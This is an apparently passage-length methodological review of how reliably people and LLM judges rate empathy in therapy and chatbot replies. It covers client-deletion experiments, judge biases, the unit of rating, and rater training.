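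As chatbots improve, the same thing could happen to empathy, and a judge's ranking of the models would then mean less.

The remaining uncertainty comes from the experts. An automated judge can't agree closely with expert ratings that are mostly noise, and in one study trained psychiatrists barely agreed with each other. Where experts do agree, as on whether a reply explores the person's feelings, judges agree with them too. A developer can check whether experts agree by having at least two of them independently rate a sample of the replies before comparing their ratings with the judge's.

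## Experiments on the cues raters respond to

Raters who agree about a therapist's empathy might all be responding to a kind voice or a habit of asking open questions. Researchers can check by changing one part of the material and seeing whether the scores change. The oldest such experiment removed the client's speech. If empathy is a fit between what a client expresses and what the therapist says back, a rater who can't hear the client is missing half of the comparison. Removing the client's speech should then make the scores less reliable, or at least change how the therapists rank.

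### Truax's deletion test and its critics

In 1966, Charles Truax had four raters use his Accurate Empathy scale to score 50 segments of therapy, both complete and with the client's words erased. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian describe the experiment in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*. The two sets of scores correlated 0.68. The four raters' joint reliability was 0.76 for the complete segments and 0.66 for the edited ones. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the scores can't be expected to correlate above √(0.76 × 0.66), or about 0.71. The observed correlation is close to that limit, so by that standard erasing the client's words made almost no difference.

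Chinsky and Rappaport (1970, 1972) concluded that Truax's raters had been responding to something in the therapist's manner that isn't part of the definition of accurate empathy. Their best argument is that a reply that suits one client can be badly wrong for another, and raters couldn't tell from the edited tapes whether a reply suited the client.

They also objected that the scale's reliability looked high because its studies used few therapists, whom raters could come to recognise. All 50 segments in the deletion test came from five people. Suppose stable differences between those five voices made up two-thirds of the variance in both sets of scores. The sets would then correlate 0.67 even if the raters' judgements of individual segments had nothing else in common. *Therapist empathy, genuineness, and warmth and patient therapeutic outcome* (Truax, 1966) likewise covered 40 patients but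 only four psychiatrists.

Truax (1972) replied in *The meaning and reliability of accurate empathy ratings*. The strongest evidence on Truax's side is his earlier study of 14 patients with schizophrenia, which Langer describes in *The Implications for Construct Validity and Rogerian Theory*. Average empathy ratings by five undergraduates who knew nothing about the cases correlated 0.77 with a composite measure of how the patients fared. If the raters had only been rewarding a pleasant manner, it is not obvious why their ratings would correlate with the patients' outcomes, although a pleasant manner might itself help patients.

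The scale can also be defended more directly, because a therapist's words often reveal what the client said. In the earlier example of the user who refused her sister a loan, the probing reply began, "You said no, and her silence feels like proof that you're bad." Without seeing the user's message, a rater could tell that she had refused somebody, that the other person had stopped speaking to her, and that she blamed herself. The reassuring reply ("I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful") reveals much less. A rater who hadn't seen the message could therefore reasonably score the probing reply higher for understanding, as long as the reply was faithful to the message.

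### Sixty-four counsellors, with and without their clients

Rennie and colleagues repeated the experiment with better controls. They used seven-minute interviews by 64 counsellors, most of them undergraduates on a counselling course, so raters had little chance to learn anyone's voice. Nine paid student volunteers played the clients, each describing a difficulty with someone important to them.

An editor copied only the counsellors' remarks onto a second tape, separating them with pauses of three to five seconds. The edited and unedited segments came from the same half of the interview for 32 of the counsellors and from different halves for the other 32, in case raters remembered the score they had given a passage.

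Two of the four raters came from a human services organisation in Guelph, Ontario, and two were graduate students at York University in Toronto. All had trained in rating empathy with Robert Carkhuff's five-level scale or a revision of it. Each rater had to return the unedited tape and its scores before receiving the edited tape.

The reliability of a single rater was poor. ICCs for pairs of raters averaged 0.32 with the client present and 0.33 with the client erased. Together, the four raters reached 0.65 and 0.69.

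| Comparison | Correlation | Expected ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Truax, same segments | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Rennie and colleagues, same half | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Rennie and colleagues, different halves | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The ceilings come from the joint reliabilities. With 32 counsellors per group, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.61 runs from about 0.33 to 0.79, so it is unclear whether the same-half and different-half results really differ. Erasing the client didn't significantly change the average score.

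The raters' background mattered far more. The Guelph raters gave an average of 1.67 and the York raters 2.35, a gap about as wide as the standard deviation within either group. Rennie and colleagues report that this gap accounted for 97.5% of the variance contributed by the four factors they tested. Those factors don't include differences between counsellors, so 97.5% is not the gap's share of the variance in all the scores. That share, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 18%, which is still large for something unrelated to the counsellor.

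### Open invitations and tone of voice

Rennie and colleagues then tried to find out what the raters had responded to. Two coders sorted the counsellors' remarks into open invitations to talk, closed questions, interpretation and advice, and a small "other" category. Two other coders classified the counsellors' voices as expressive (energetic and caring), usual, or distorted (thin, low in energy or oddly pitched). The table shows how each feature correlated with the four raters' average empathy score.

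| Feature | Client present | Client erased |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitations to talk | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Expressive voice | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Usual voice | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| Closed questions | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Interpretation and advice | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Distorted voice | −0.26 | −0.08 |

A regression on all six features gave a multiple correlation of 0.56 in both conditions, so the features explained 31% of the variance in the scores. The usual correction for fitting six predictors to 64 people lowers this to about 24%. Open invitations and usual voice were the strongest predictors both times. Usual voice had little correlation with empathy on its own, so its high rank depends on the other features in the equation. I put more weight on the simpler finding that raters gave higher scores to counsellors with expressive voices.

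Rennie and colleagues conclude that raters attend more to a counsellor's style than to how each response relates to what the client has just said. The evidence is suggestive, but "style" is a broad term here. Their open invitations seem to include reflections of the client's feelings, which are supposed to score well on Carkhuff's scale. Most of the variance in the scores also remains unexplained. The effect of one cue may have depended on the client. Raters marked counsellors down more for interpretation and advice when they could hear the client, but the difference was not statistically significant.

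Blanck, Rosenthal and Vannicelli (1984), in *Speaking to and About Patients*, separated voice from words more cleanly by filtering clips of therapists' speech so that judges heard the tone without the content. Therapists' tone when talking about a patient predicted their tone when talking to that patient. The judges rated tone, not empathy, but the result shows that listeners get consistent information from a voice even without words. Video seems to add less. Steinitz (1976), in *Perspectives on Psychotherapy Process and Empathy*, cites a 1968 study by Shapiro in which empathy ratings from sound alone correlated 0.70 with ratings from sound and video.

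### What a high correlation proves

The two deletion tests show that the therapist's side of a conversation contains enough cues to reproduce much of the usual ranking. They don't show that raters ignore the client's side when it is included. In ordinary counselling, therapists who ask open questions in a caring voice may also tend to understand their clients, so judging their style would produce a similar ranking to judging how well their responses fit the client.

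How much a rater needs to hear the client also depends on how much the therapist's empathy varies. If empathy is a stable trait, recognising a generally empathic person from their manner is a reasonable shortcut. Steinitz reviews conflicting evidence on this. Some studies found therapists "remarkably consistent" over time, while two from 1973 suggested that a therapist's empathy varied between sessions and even within one.

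The comparison with inter-rater reliability is imperfect too. The same four people rated both tapes, so a rater with an unusual dislike of one counsellor's voice probably marked that counsellor down twice. This lowers agreement between raters but raises the correlation between the two versions. A better baseline would be the correlation when the same raters score the complete tape twice. If that were 0.85, a fall to 0.61 would mean that the client's words affected the ratings. Neither experiment seems to have included this baseline.

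Rennie and colleagues' raters may also have remembered the clients. Nine clients spoke to 64 counsellors, so each client's problem came up about seven times on the unedited tape, which the raters always heard first. When they later heard a counsellor with the client's speech replaced by silence, they could often have guessed which client it was.

### Position, length and labels in LLM judges

Researchers can run cleaner experiments on LLM judges than on human raters, because a judge given a fresh prompt isn't influenced by the version it scored before. Most of these experiments use general tasks, so they show which cues could affect empathy scores but don't measure how much they do.

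Position is the easiest cue to test, since the researcher only has to swap the order of two replies. Norman and colleagues found that models' preference for one position ranged from 0.2 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points in Qwen 3 8B. Closely related models differed widely, with a bias of 12.5 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models were not always less biased. Of two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.4 points and GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3.

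A judge with no overall preference for either position can still reverse individual verdicts when the replies are swapped, if reversals in opposite directions cancel out. The median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini reversed 12.7% and 38.0%, respectively. Choosing between two competent, sympathetic replies may also be hard, so an evaluator would do well to run every comparison in both orders. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) does this and adds a conservative rule for ties, but acknowledges that other biases may remain.

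Norman and colleagues' results suggest that length had little effect on the judges' verdicts. Across all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. But they used a single rubric and compared naturally occurring answers, so they didn't test what happens when someone pads a reply without improving it.

The human labels may be flawed even if the judge has little length bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that saw only the surface form of answers. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often by sharing their superficial preferences.

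Empathy studies often change several cues at once. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), LLM judges matched human orderings almost perfectly when one reply was empathetic and the other was short and neutral. The replies also differed in length, so a judge that preferred the longer one would have done well. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) instead tells its judge to penalise length strictly. This may counter a bias toward longer replies, but it could also lower a reply's score for an extra sentence that shows understanding of the user.

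Changing length alone is difficult. Chen and colleagues padded scientific claims, but their three human annotators often disagreed about whether the padding had changed the meaning. Phrases such as "as is well known" added a new claim. Similarly, padding a chatbot's reply with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" would add sympathy as well as words.

Source labels can influence an LLM judge even when the text stays the same. *The Silent Judge* (2025) showed LLM judges pairs of stories, with one labelled as written by a human and the other as written by an LLM. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled human and 62% when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 61%. The effect was only 4 to 6 points when the judges compared answers instead of stories. Anyone using an LLM judge to compare counsellors with chatbots should therefore remove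 all signs of the source.

Self-preference is harder to isolate, because a judge may favour its own replies because they are better. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM judges recognised and favoured their own text. For empathy, the nearest test is Yao and colleagues' study, but GPT-4o scored even Claude's speeches higher than Claude did. Comparing how each judge scored the two models' speeches relative to each other would correct for GPT-4o's generosity. If each model gave its own speeches a larger advantage than the other model gave them, quality alone would not explain the difference.

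Emotional vocabulary has had even less direct testing. *Scoring with Large Language Models* (2024) trained classifiers on MITI codes and 15 explicit components of empathy, and these classifiers matched the best LLMs at scoring empathy in one set of dialogues. Like Rennie and colleagues' regression, this result shows that a list of features can predict the scores, but not that the LLM judges used those features. To test whether they did, someone would have to add or remove feeling words while keeping the rest of a reply fixed.

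### Whether judges notice a change in meaning

Most research on judge bias asks whether a score stays the same when it should. Chen and colleagues also asked whether it changes when it should, and defined a measure for each:

S = P(verdict stays the same | the edit preserves what is being judged)

R = P(verdict changes | the edit alters what is being judged)

A judge that gives every reply a 5 has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, using human annotators to decide which edits made a claim stronger or broader. At comparable settings, S averaged 0.945 but R averaged only 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two-thirds of these edits.

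| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | No | 2.9% |
| Register | No | 5.3% |
| Order of clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Removing a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Adding an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Extending the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |

The result for hedges is a reason to be cautious about empathy rubrics. "Perhaps you've wanted to be free of her for years" is a guess about the user's feelings, but without "perhaps" it becomes an assertion. The higher stages of Truax's scale depend on that difference. Judges might be more alert to it in a conversation than in a scientific claim, but that isn't a safe assumption.

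### The missing test for chatbots

No published study appears to have hidden or swapped the user's message to see whether an LLM judge's empathy scores change. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) had 500 people read posts from people seeking support and then rate 593 replies, some written by humans and some by three LLMs. Researchers could have an LLM judge score the same replies with and without the posts. If a reply is general enough to suit almost any post, hiding the post should barely affect its score.

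Hiding the message would have the same weakness as erasing the client, since raters could infer the message from a specific reply. Changing the message is a stronger test. The user might write, "I told my sister I can't lend her money again, and now she won't speak to me. Honestly, it's a relief." The earlier replies, "That sounds really painful" and "her silence feels like proof that you're bad", now both name the wrong feeling, so their empathy scores should fall sharply.

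The new message should keep most of the old wording, because a judge might otherwise react to overlapping vocabulary. People can also respond to this cue. *Accurate Empathy and Rorschach Interpretation* (Freeze, 1984) cites a 1983 study by Hammer in which matching a client's sensory verbs, such as answering "I don't see how" with another word about seeing, increased perceived empathy.

As controls, the researchers should also score the original pairs more than once, to learn how much the judge's scores vary anyway, and make a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding that the argument happened on a Tuesday. They could then compare how the scores for empathy and positive regard change. The reassuring reply misunderstands the user who feels relieved but is still warm toward her, so its positive regard score should fall much less than its empathy score. If both scores fell equally, or neither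 moved, the judge would probably be rating a general impression of the reply.

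## Rating a turn, a segment, a session or a whole model

The unit of analysis is the material that receives one score. For empathy, it can be a single turn, a segment of a few exchanges, a whole session, or all the replies a model gives in a test. The choice of unit affects what raters can see, even if the rubric stays the same.

In an example from Carl Rogers, a facilitator offers a man the words "angry" and "dissatisfied" before "disappointed" fits. A rater who scored each turn separately would record a miss, a near miss and a hit. A rater who scored the whole segment would see the facilitator adjusting each guess to the man's last answer, and might reasonably score the segment higher than the average of the three turns.

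Raters who have a whole session can also see whether the facilitator is still attentive after forty minutes and what happens after a misunderstanding. But they can't tell from a session with one client how the facilitator treats people in general. To learn how empathic a chatbot tends to be, researchers need its conversations with many users.

Some evidence suggests that single turns miss what matters. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023) combined 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the presence of empathic reflections and the effectiveness of therapy. Elliott recommends studying sequences in which a client gives the therapist an opening, and the therapist responds and then adjusts to the client's confirmation or correction.

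### How well a segment represents a session

Researchers have long rated segments of sessions to save time. CASAA designed the MITI for one pass through 20 minutes of a session, and *Rating motivational interviewing fidelity from thin slices* (2018) explains that coding many therapists and sessions quickly becomes impractical. Donald Kiesler and colleagues studied the length and position of segments in the 1960s, and Jim Mintz and Lester Luborsky compared segments with whole sessions in 1971.

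A segment's position in the session matters if the conversation changes as the session goes on. *Psychotherapy process as a function of the time segment sampled* (Karl and Abeles, 1969) compared the five ten-minute segments of the therapy hour for 25 clients. Karl's thesis reports a marked tendency for some kinds of content to appear more in certain segments.

Friedlander, Ellis and colleagues (1988), in *Generalizing From Segments to Sessions*, found that where a segment started made little difference to their measures of clients and counsellors. They still advised against using a segment of any size to represent an individual session. When they combined many interviews, fairly small segments were enough. This makes sense if most of the error is random. A ten-minute segment may show one counsellor at their best and another at their worst, and these errors cancel out in an average over many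 counsellors but not in either one's score.

In *How much of a psychotherapy session must be viewed* (Lewin and Berman, 2021), observers rated 48 therapists on qualities including empathy after watching one minute, five minutes, 15 minutes or all of a session. Ratings of the clips generally correlated only modestly with ratings of the full session, and for empathy the longer clips were not reliably better than the shorter ones. The observers' confidence did not indicate how closely their clip ratings matched the full-session ratings.

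Disagreement among observers probably lowered those correlations somewhat. But Lewin (2019) reports in *How Much of a Therapy Session Must be Viewed* that observers could rate the brief clips reliably. Ratings of short excerpts can therefore be reliable and still represent the whole session poorly.

Projects that use the MITI also choose their 20 minutes in different ways. *Disseminating skills to carers of people with eating disorders* took them at random after excluding the first and last five minutes, whereas *Increasing Older Adult Involvement in Geriatric Assessment* picked a part that focused on changing a behaviour. The second method probably captures more counselling and less routine talk, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A chatbot test that scores only the first reply is also selective, because the model hasn't yet misunderstood the user or had to respond to a correction.

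Ratings of a segment can reliably measure responsiveness only if the therapists or models differ in it. In *Relational interventions in psychotherapy*, Ulberg, Ness and colleagues (2016) had two psychiatrists rate ten-minute excerpts from the middle of therapy sessions. On one item, they rated how naturally the therapist's remark connected with what the patient had been saying. For one type of remark, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was −0.16, although the raters' averages were 3.2 and 3.1 on a scale that ran to 4. These therapists had 10 to 25 years' experience and seldom said anything disconnected, so the raters had little variation to detect. Chatbots' replies also usually stay on the subject, so a similar item might work no better for them.

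### The same ratings scored by utterance and by session

Gumz, Neubauer and colleagues (2017), in *A bottom-up approach to assess verbal therapeutic techniques*, used one set of ratings to calculate reliability for both utterances and sessions. Three raters scored 8,717 therapist utterances from 38 psychodynamic sessions, rating from 0 to 5 how far each of 37 categories of technique applied. A category's session score was its share of all the points given to categories of the same type in that session.

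| Category | ICC for one utterance | ICC for a session |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Repeating or paraphrasing | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Validation | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Expressing sympathy | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Pointing out a pattern | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Adding new meaning | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Average of all categories | 0.68 | 0.80 |

These figures are for a single rater. Session scores were usually more reliable because a rater who scores one utterance too high may score another too low, and these errors cancel out in the total.

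Adding new meaning is an exception. Sessions varied almost as much on this as on exploring (standard deviations of 4.8 and 5.8 percentage points), so a narrow range of scores probably isn't the full explanation. The raters may have had different thresholds for what counted as new. A rater with a low threshold would overcount new meaning in every session, and adding up more utterances wouldn't correct that. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.66.

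Gumz and colleagues restricted the categories to what is directly observable in the words. They classed empathy as a latent quality that takes more inference to judge, so 0.80 does not estimate how reliably someone can rate a session for empathy.

A reliable session total can also hide disagreement about individual remarks. If two coders each count ten reflections but agree on only five of them, their totals still match. In *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity*, Lord, Can and colleagues (2015) found that session totals from five trials were generally more reliable than codes for individual utterances. They suggest that the usual method of reporting reliability may be biased. A developer who trains a model on ratings of individual replies needs to know the reliability of individual ratings, because the training uses each one separately.

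### Turns and segments scored by a language model

In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) chose a unit of rating to suit each quality. Their LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored empathy one therapist turn at a time, with the client's two previous utterances as context, and scored rapport, the bond between therapist and client, over whole segments.

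The researchers checked the judge's ratings against those of trained students, most or all of whom had studied some psychology. Three students rated each of 50 turns for empathy, and six rated each of 200 segments for rapport. The first three qualities in the table are EPITOME's components, and reflection comes from motivational interviewing.

| Quality | Unit | Between students, ICC | Judge and students, ICC | Judge and students, correlation |
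|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Turn | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Interpretations | Turn | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Explorations | Turn | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Reflection | Turn | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Rapport | Segment | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Despite the ICC of 0.81, the other columns don't suggest that segments are easier to judge than turns. The judge's plain correlation with the students was no higher for rapport than for most parts of empathy. All the ICCs also describe averaged ratings, and the average of six students was fairly reliable for rapport even though each student's own ratings were unreliable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one student's reliability was about 0.30 for rapport and between 0.37 and 0.61 for the parts of empathy.

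The best judge for one unit may not be the best for another. When the researchers tested six LLMs as judges, Claude Opus 4.8 came second for empathy in single turns, with an average ICC of 0.82, but last for rapport in segments, with 0.70. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first for rapport, with 0.87, and fifth for empathy, with 0.77. The empathy set had only 50 turns, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, a developer who has validated a judge on single replies should validate it again before using it on longer conversations.

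### From single replies to whole models

Averaging a model's scores over many replies usually improves agreement, as it did in the MentalAlign-70k dataset. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives figures for both single replies and model averages. Contreras gave 25 models the same 20 prompts and collected five replies to each prompt from each model, for a total of 2,500. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 crowdworkers rated 300 of them.

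The ratings covered five qualities, none of which is empathy. The closest is responsiveness, which includes adapting to the user, enthusiasm and rapport.

| Quality | Humans and judges, one reply (ICC) | Humans and judges, model averages (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 |

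The columns use different statistics, but plain correlations were also higher for model averages (0.38 to 0.78) than for single replies (0.14 to 0.60). All these figures may be somewhat too high, because Contreras chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores.

Averaging ratings over many replies cannot remove an error that recurs in every rating. The judges' verbosity ratings for the models correlated 0.87 with average reply length, while the humans' ratings correlated only 0.44 with it. A judge that equates length with verbosity will overrate the verbosity of a model that writes long replies, however many it rates. Using several judges won't help much if they all make the same error.

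### How a model's average can look too reliable

Errors tied to a particular model are easy to overlook. Wasserman, Levy and Loken (2009) point out in *Generalizability theory in psychotherapy research* that the usual ICC assumes scores vary because of differences between the people rated and between the coders. Generalizability theory separates more sources of variance, and Hoyt and Melby (1999) recommended it to counselling researchers for that reason in *Dependability of measurement in counseling psychology*.

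Suppose one LLM judge scores empathy for several chatbots, and the variance in its scores has four sources:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between models | 0.10 |
| Real differences between replies from the same model | 0.40 |
| The judge's bias for or against particular models | 0.05 |
| Everything else, including random error | 0.45 |

The judge's general leniency is missing because it raises every model's score equally.

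If the developer wants to know how good a particular reply is, the first two sources both count as real differences. They add up to 0.50 of the total of 1.00, so the reliability of a single score is 0.50.

If the developer wants to know how good the model is, only the first source counts. Differences between a model's replies are now a nuisance, because the test may have drawn an unusually good or bad sample of them. For an average over n replies:

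Reliability = V(models) / (V(models) + V(replies)/n + V(judge × model) + V(residual)/n)

V(judge × model) is the variance from the judge's bias for or against particular models. It isn't divided by n, because the bias affects every reply from the same model. With 50 replies per model, the reliability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.008 + 0.05 + 0.009), or about 0.60. Leaving out the bias term would raise the estimate to 0.85.

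| Replies per model | One judge | One judge, bias ignored | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The last column assumes that all three judges score every reply and that their biases are independent. With one judge, no number of replies can raise the reliability above 0.67. Dividing the replies among the judges requires fewer scores. If each judge scores a different 17 replies from every model, the reliability is 0.75 with 51 scores per model.

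A developer with only one judge can't detect that judge's bias from its scores. If the judge scores two separate batches of 50 replies per model, the model averages from the two batches will correlate at about 0.90, because the same bias is in both.

A real test would start by estimating these variances. *Evaluating psychotherapist competence* (2021) used a suitable design, in which 11 psychologists rated 129 five-minute clips of eight trainees with 22 clients. This design let the researchers forecast how the number of raters, the number of clients and the length of observation would affect the result. A chatbot version would replace the trainees with models and the clients with users.

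Real differences between models may be even smaller than in the invented example. In Contreras's study, each model's average human rating was based on a median of 37 ratings, and the reliability of these averages was 0.47 for responsiveness. By the Spearman-Brown formula, differences between models made up only about 2% of the variance in a single rating, and a reliability of 0.80 would require around 170 ratings per model.

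The variety of the material matters as well as the amount. Fifty replies to five prompts are less informative than fifty replies to fifty prompts, because a model may happen to handle one of the five situations badly. *Is a motivational interviewing based lifestyle intervention for obese pregnant women* took a similar precaution with people, aiming to code at least four sessions with different patients before scoring a practitioner.

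### Testing whether regard is unconditional

Raters can't tell from a single reply whether a model's regard is unconditional. They can tell over several turns if the user happens to say something that tests the model's acceptance. Researchers can also create that test with matched prompts that differ only in the user's conduct.

With the earlier pair of messages, in which the user either refused her sister a loan or stole money from her, the difference between the average ratings of the model's replies measures how conditional its regard is:

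D = average regard after the refusal − average regard after the theft

When D is near zero, the model shows about the same regard whichever of the two things the user did, though that regard may be low.

A judge's general leniency and any bias toward a particular model cancel out in this comparison because they affect both averages equally. With the variances from the earlier example and 50 matched pairs covering different kinds of conduct, the standard error of D would be about 0.18 points, which is small enough to detect a drop of half a point but not a tenth of a point.

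Raters have to read the user's message, so they may disapprove of the theft themselves, and that bias doesn't cancel out. Researchers can check for it by attaching an identical reply to both messages, such as "It sounds as though you're being very hard on yourself. What do you wish she knew?" If raters find the reply less accepting when the user is a thief, at least some of D comes from the raters and not from the model.

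Matched opening messages also can't show whether a model's regard lasts through a long or hostile conversation. To test this, researchers can write a conversation of about ten turns, change only the user's last message, and compare the model's next replies. Fixing the earlier turns ensures that the two versions differ only in that message, but the model is continuing a conversation it didn't write.

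### Which decisions each unit supports

Single-turn scores can be used to check wording, such as whether a reply names the user's feeling or gives unwanted advice. Developers can also use them in bulk to filter training data, where some random errors are tolerable. But a single score with a reliability of 0.50 is weak grounds for rejecting a particular reply, so a second judge or a person should review doubtful cases.

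Segments are the better unit for deciding whether a new version of a model handles corrections better than the old one. The developer can collect many short exchanges in which a user says "No, that's not it" and compare the two versions' average ratings. Friedlander and colleagues found that segments are much safer for comparing groups than for judging one conversation.

To claim that a chatbot can support someone through a long conversation, an evaluator needs ratings of complete sessions. Lewin and Berman's longer clips were hardly better than a single minute for judging empathy, so the evaluator shouldn't assume that reading a third of the transcript is a reasonable compromise.

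Model averages are the right unit for ranking models if several judges contribute to them. If averages from one judge have a reliability of 0.60, a second judge scoring its own sample of replies would agree with the first about which of two models is more empathic only about 70% of the time.

A good average is weak evidence that a model never says anything cruel. If 49 replies score 4.5 and one scores 1, the average is still 4.43. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should therefore count the bad replies separately, and in a much larger sample. Even if none of 50 replies is cruel, the true rate of cruel replies could still be as high as about 6%.

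## What training and tighter rubrics can change

When raters disagree about empathy, researchers usually give them more training or rewrite the rubric to leave less to interpretation. Either can raise agreement a good deal, but raters may end up agreeing about something that is easier to see than empathy.

### How therapy raters learn a scale

Trainees usually start with the manual, then score practice sessions, compare their scores with an expert's or one another's, and talk through the differences. They move on to the real material once their agreement reaches a threshold, which was 0.60 for Teta's judges. In a long study they keep meeting and checking their agreement, in case their standards drift.

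In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). An addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist studied the manual and 20 example transcripts. They then coded three rounds of ten transcripts, settling disagreements by discussion, before coding 100 new ones to test their reliability. Jha and colleagues don't report how many hours this took or how well the two agreed at the start, so the effect of the training is unknown.

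*Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries* (Singla, Weobong and colleagues, 2014) gives before-and-after figures for lay therapists in Goa, India, who rated one another's sessions. The therapists had no health qualifications but had taken a three-week course in counselling people with depression or drinking problems. In weekly groups, they listened to a full recording of one member's session, scored it independently and then discussed their scores. Experts scored the same sessions. The meetings lasted up to 90 minutes, so a therapist could have spent about 65 hours in them over ten months.

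One of their scales, for general skills, has ten items scored from 0 to 4, including empathy, a non-judgemental attitude and the use of open questions.

| Stage | Experts' average | Fellow therapists' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, groups led by experts | 2.16 | 2.36 | 0.20 |
| 2, groups led by therapists | 2.30 | 2.56 | 0.26 |
| 3, the start of the main trial | 2.56 | 2.67 | 0.11 |

By the third stage, practice had roughly halved the gap between the lay therapists' average scores and the experts', and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Singla and colleagues conclude that lay therapists can learn to assess each other's sessions as well as experts do. But two groups can have the same average and still disagree about which sessions were better. The published averages, standard deviations and t-values imply that the therapists' scores correlated with the experts' at about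 0.6 in the first stage and about 0.5 in the third, so there is no sign that practice improved this agreement.

The lower correlation may partly reflect a more uniform group, since only 12 of the 19 therapists continued after the first stage. The lay therapists agreed among themselves about as well as the experts did, with averaged intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.62 and 0.64. The lay therapists knew whose session they were scoring, which might have made their ratings more generous.

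Drift can be hard to detect. A routine agreement check will catch one rater becoming stricter than another, but if all the raters become more lenient together, their scores rise while their agreement stays the same. In Goa, both experts and fellow therapists gave higher scores at each stage. The therapists had probably improved, but growing leniency would produce the same pattern. Researchers can distinguish the two by having raters rescore old recordings mixed in with the new ones.

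Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked for drift among clinicians rating chatbot conversations. After each batch of 30 conversations, they recalculated agreement on everything rated so far and gave the clinicians general feedback. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 after the first batch, 0.78 after the second and 0.77 after the third. The decline is small, and the later conversations may have been harder to rate, since each batch came from a different chatbot. Bentley and colleagues note that agreement might have fallen further without the feedback.

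### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Trained psychiatrists barely agreed with one another in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in severity and in how directly the user described the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, producing 360 replies.

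Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes calibrating their ratings. They reviewed the scales, discussed the wording of the levels, rated practice examples and compared their scores as a group. Each then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight scales, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

| Scale | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
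| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

The "empathy and validation" scale covers warmth, compassion and the absence of stigma, so it is closer to positive regard than to expressed empathy. The active listening scale is closer to expressed empathy because it covers how well a reply reflects and paraphrases. Of the eight scales, raters agreed most on active listening, but their agreement was still poor by the usual standards.

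The most generous psychiatrist's average was 1.24 points above the strictest one's on empathy and validation, and the gap on boundaries was 1.69 points. Across all the scales, the psychiatrists also disagreed somewhat more about replies on suicide than about those on ADHD. Their scores were an average of 0.60 points from the mean of the three for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD.

Interviews after the ratings showed that the three experts had different clinical outlooks. Expert A put safety first and asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?" A reply that did no harm generally passed, even if it offered little help. Expert B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot seldom knows, and was the strictest rater overall.

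Jafari and colleagues conclude that the low figures reflect the psychiatrists' disagreement on principle, not measurement error. They doubt that more calibration would help, because discussion can't uncover a correct answer if none exists. As Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." In their view, psychiatrists who talked long enough to agree might only be conforming to the group, and a forced consensus would require someone to give up a defensible approach to care.

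### How much of the disagreement was principled

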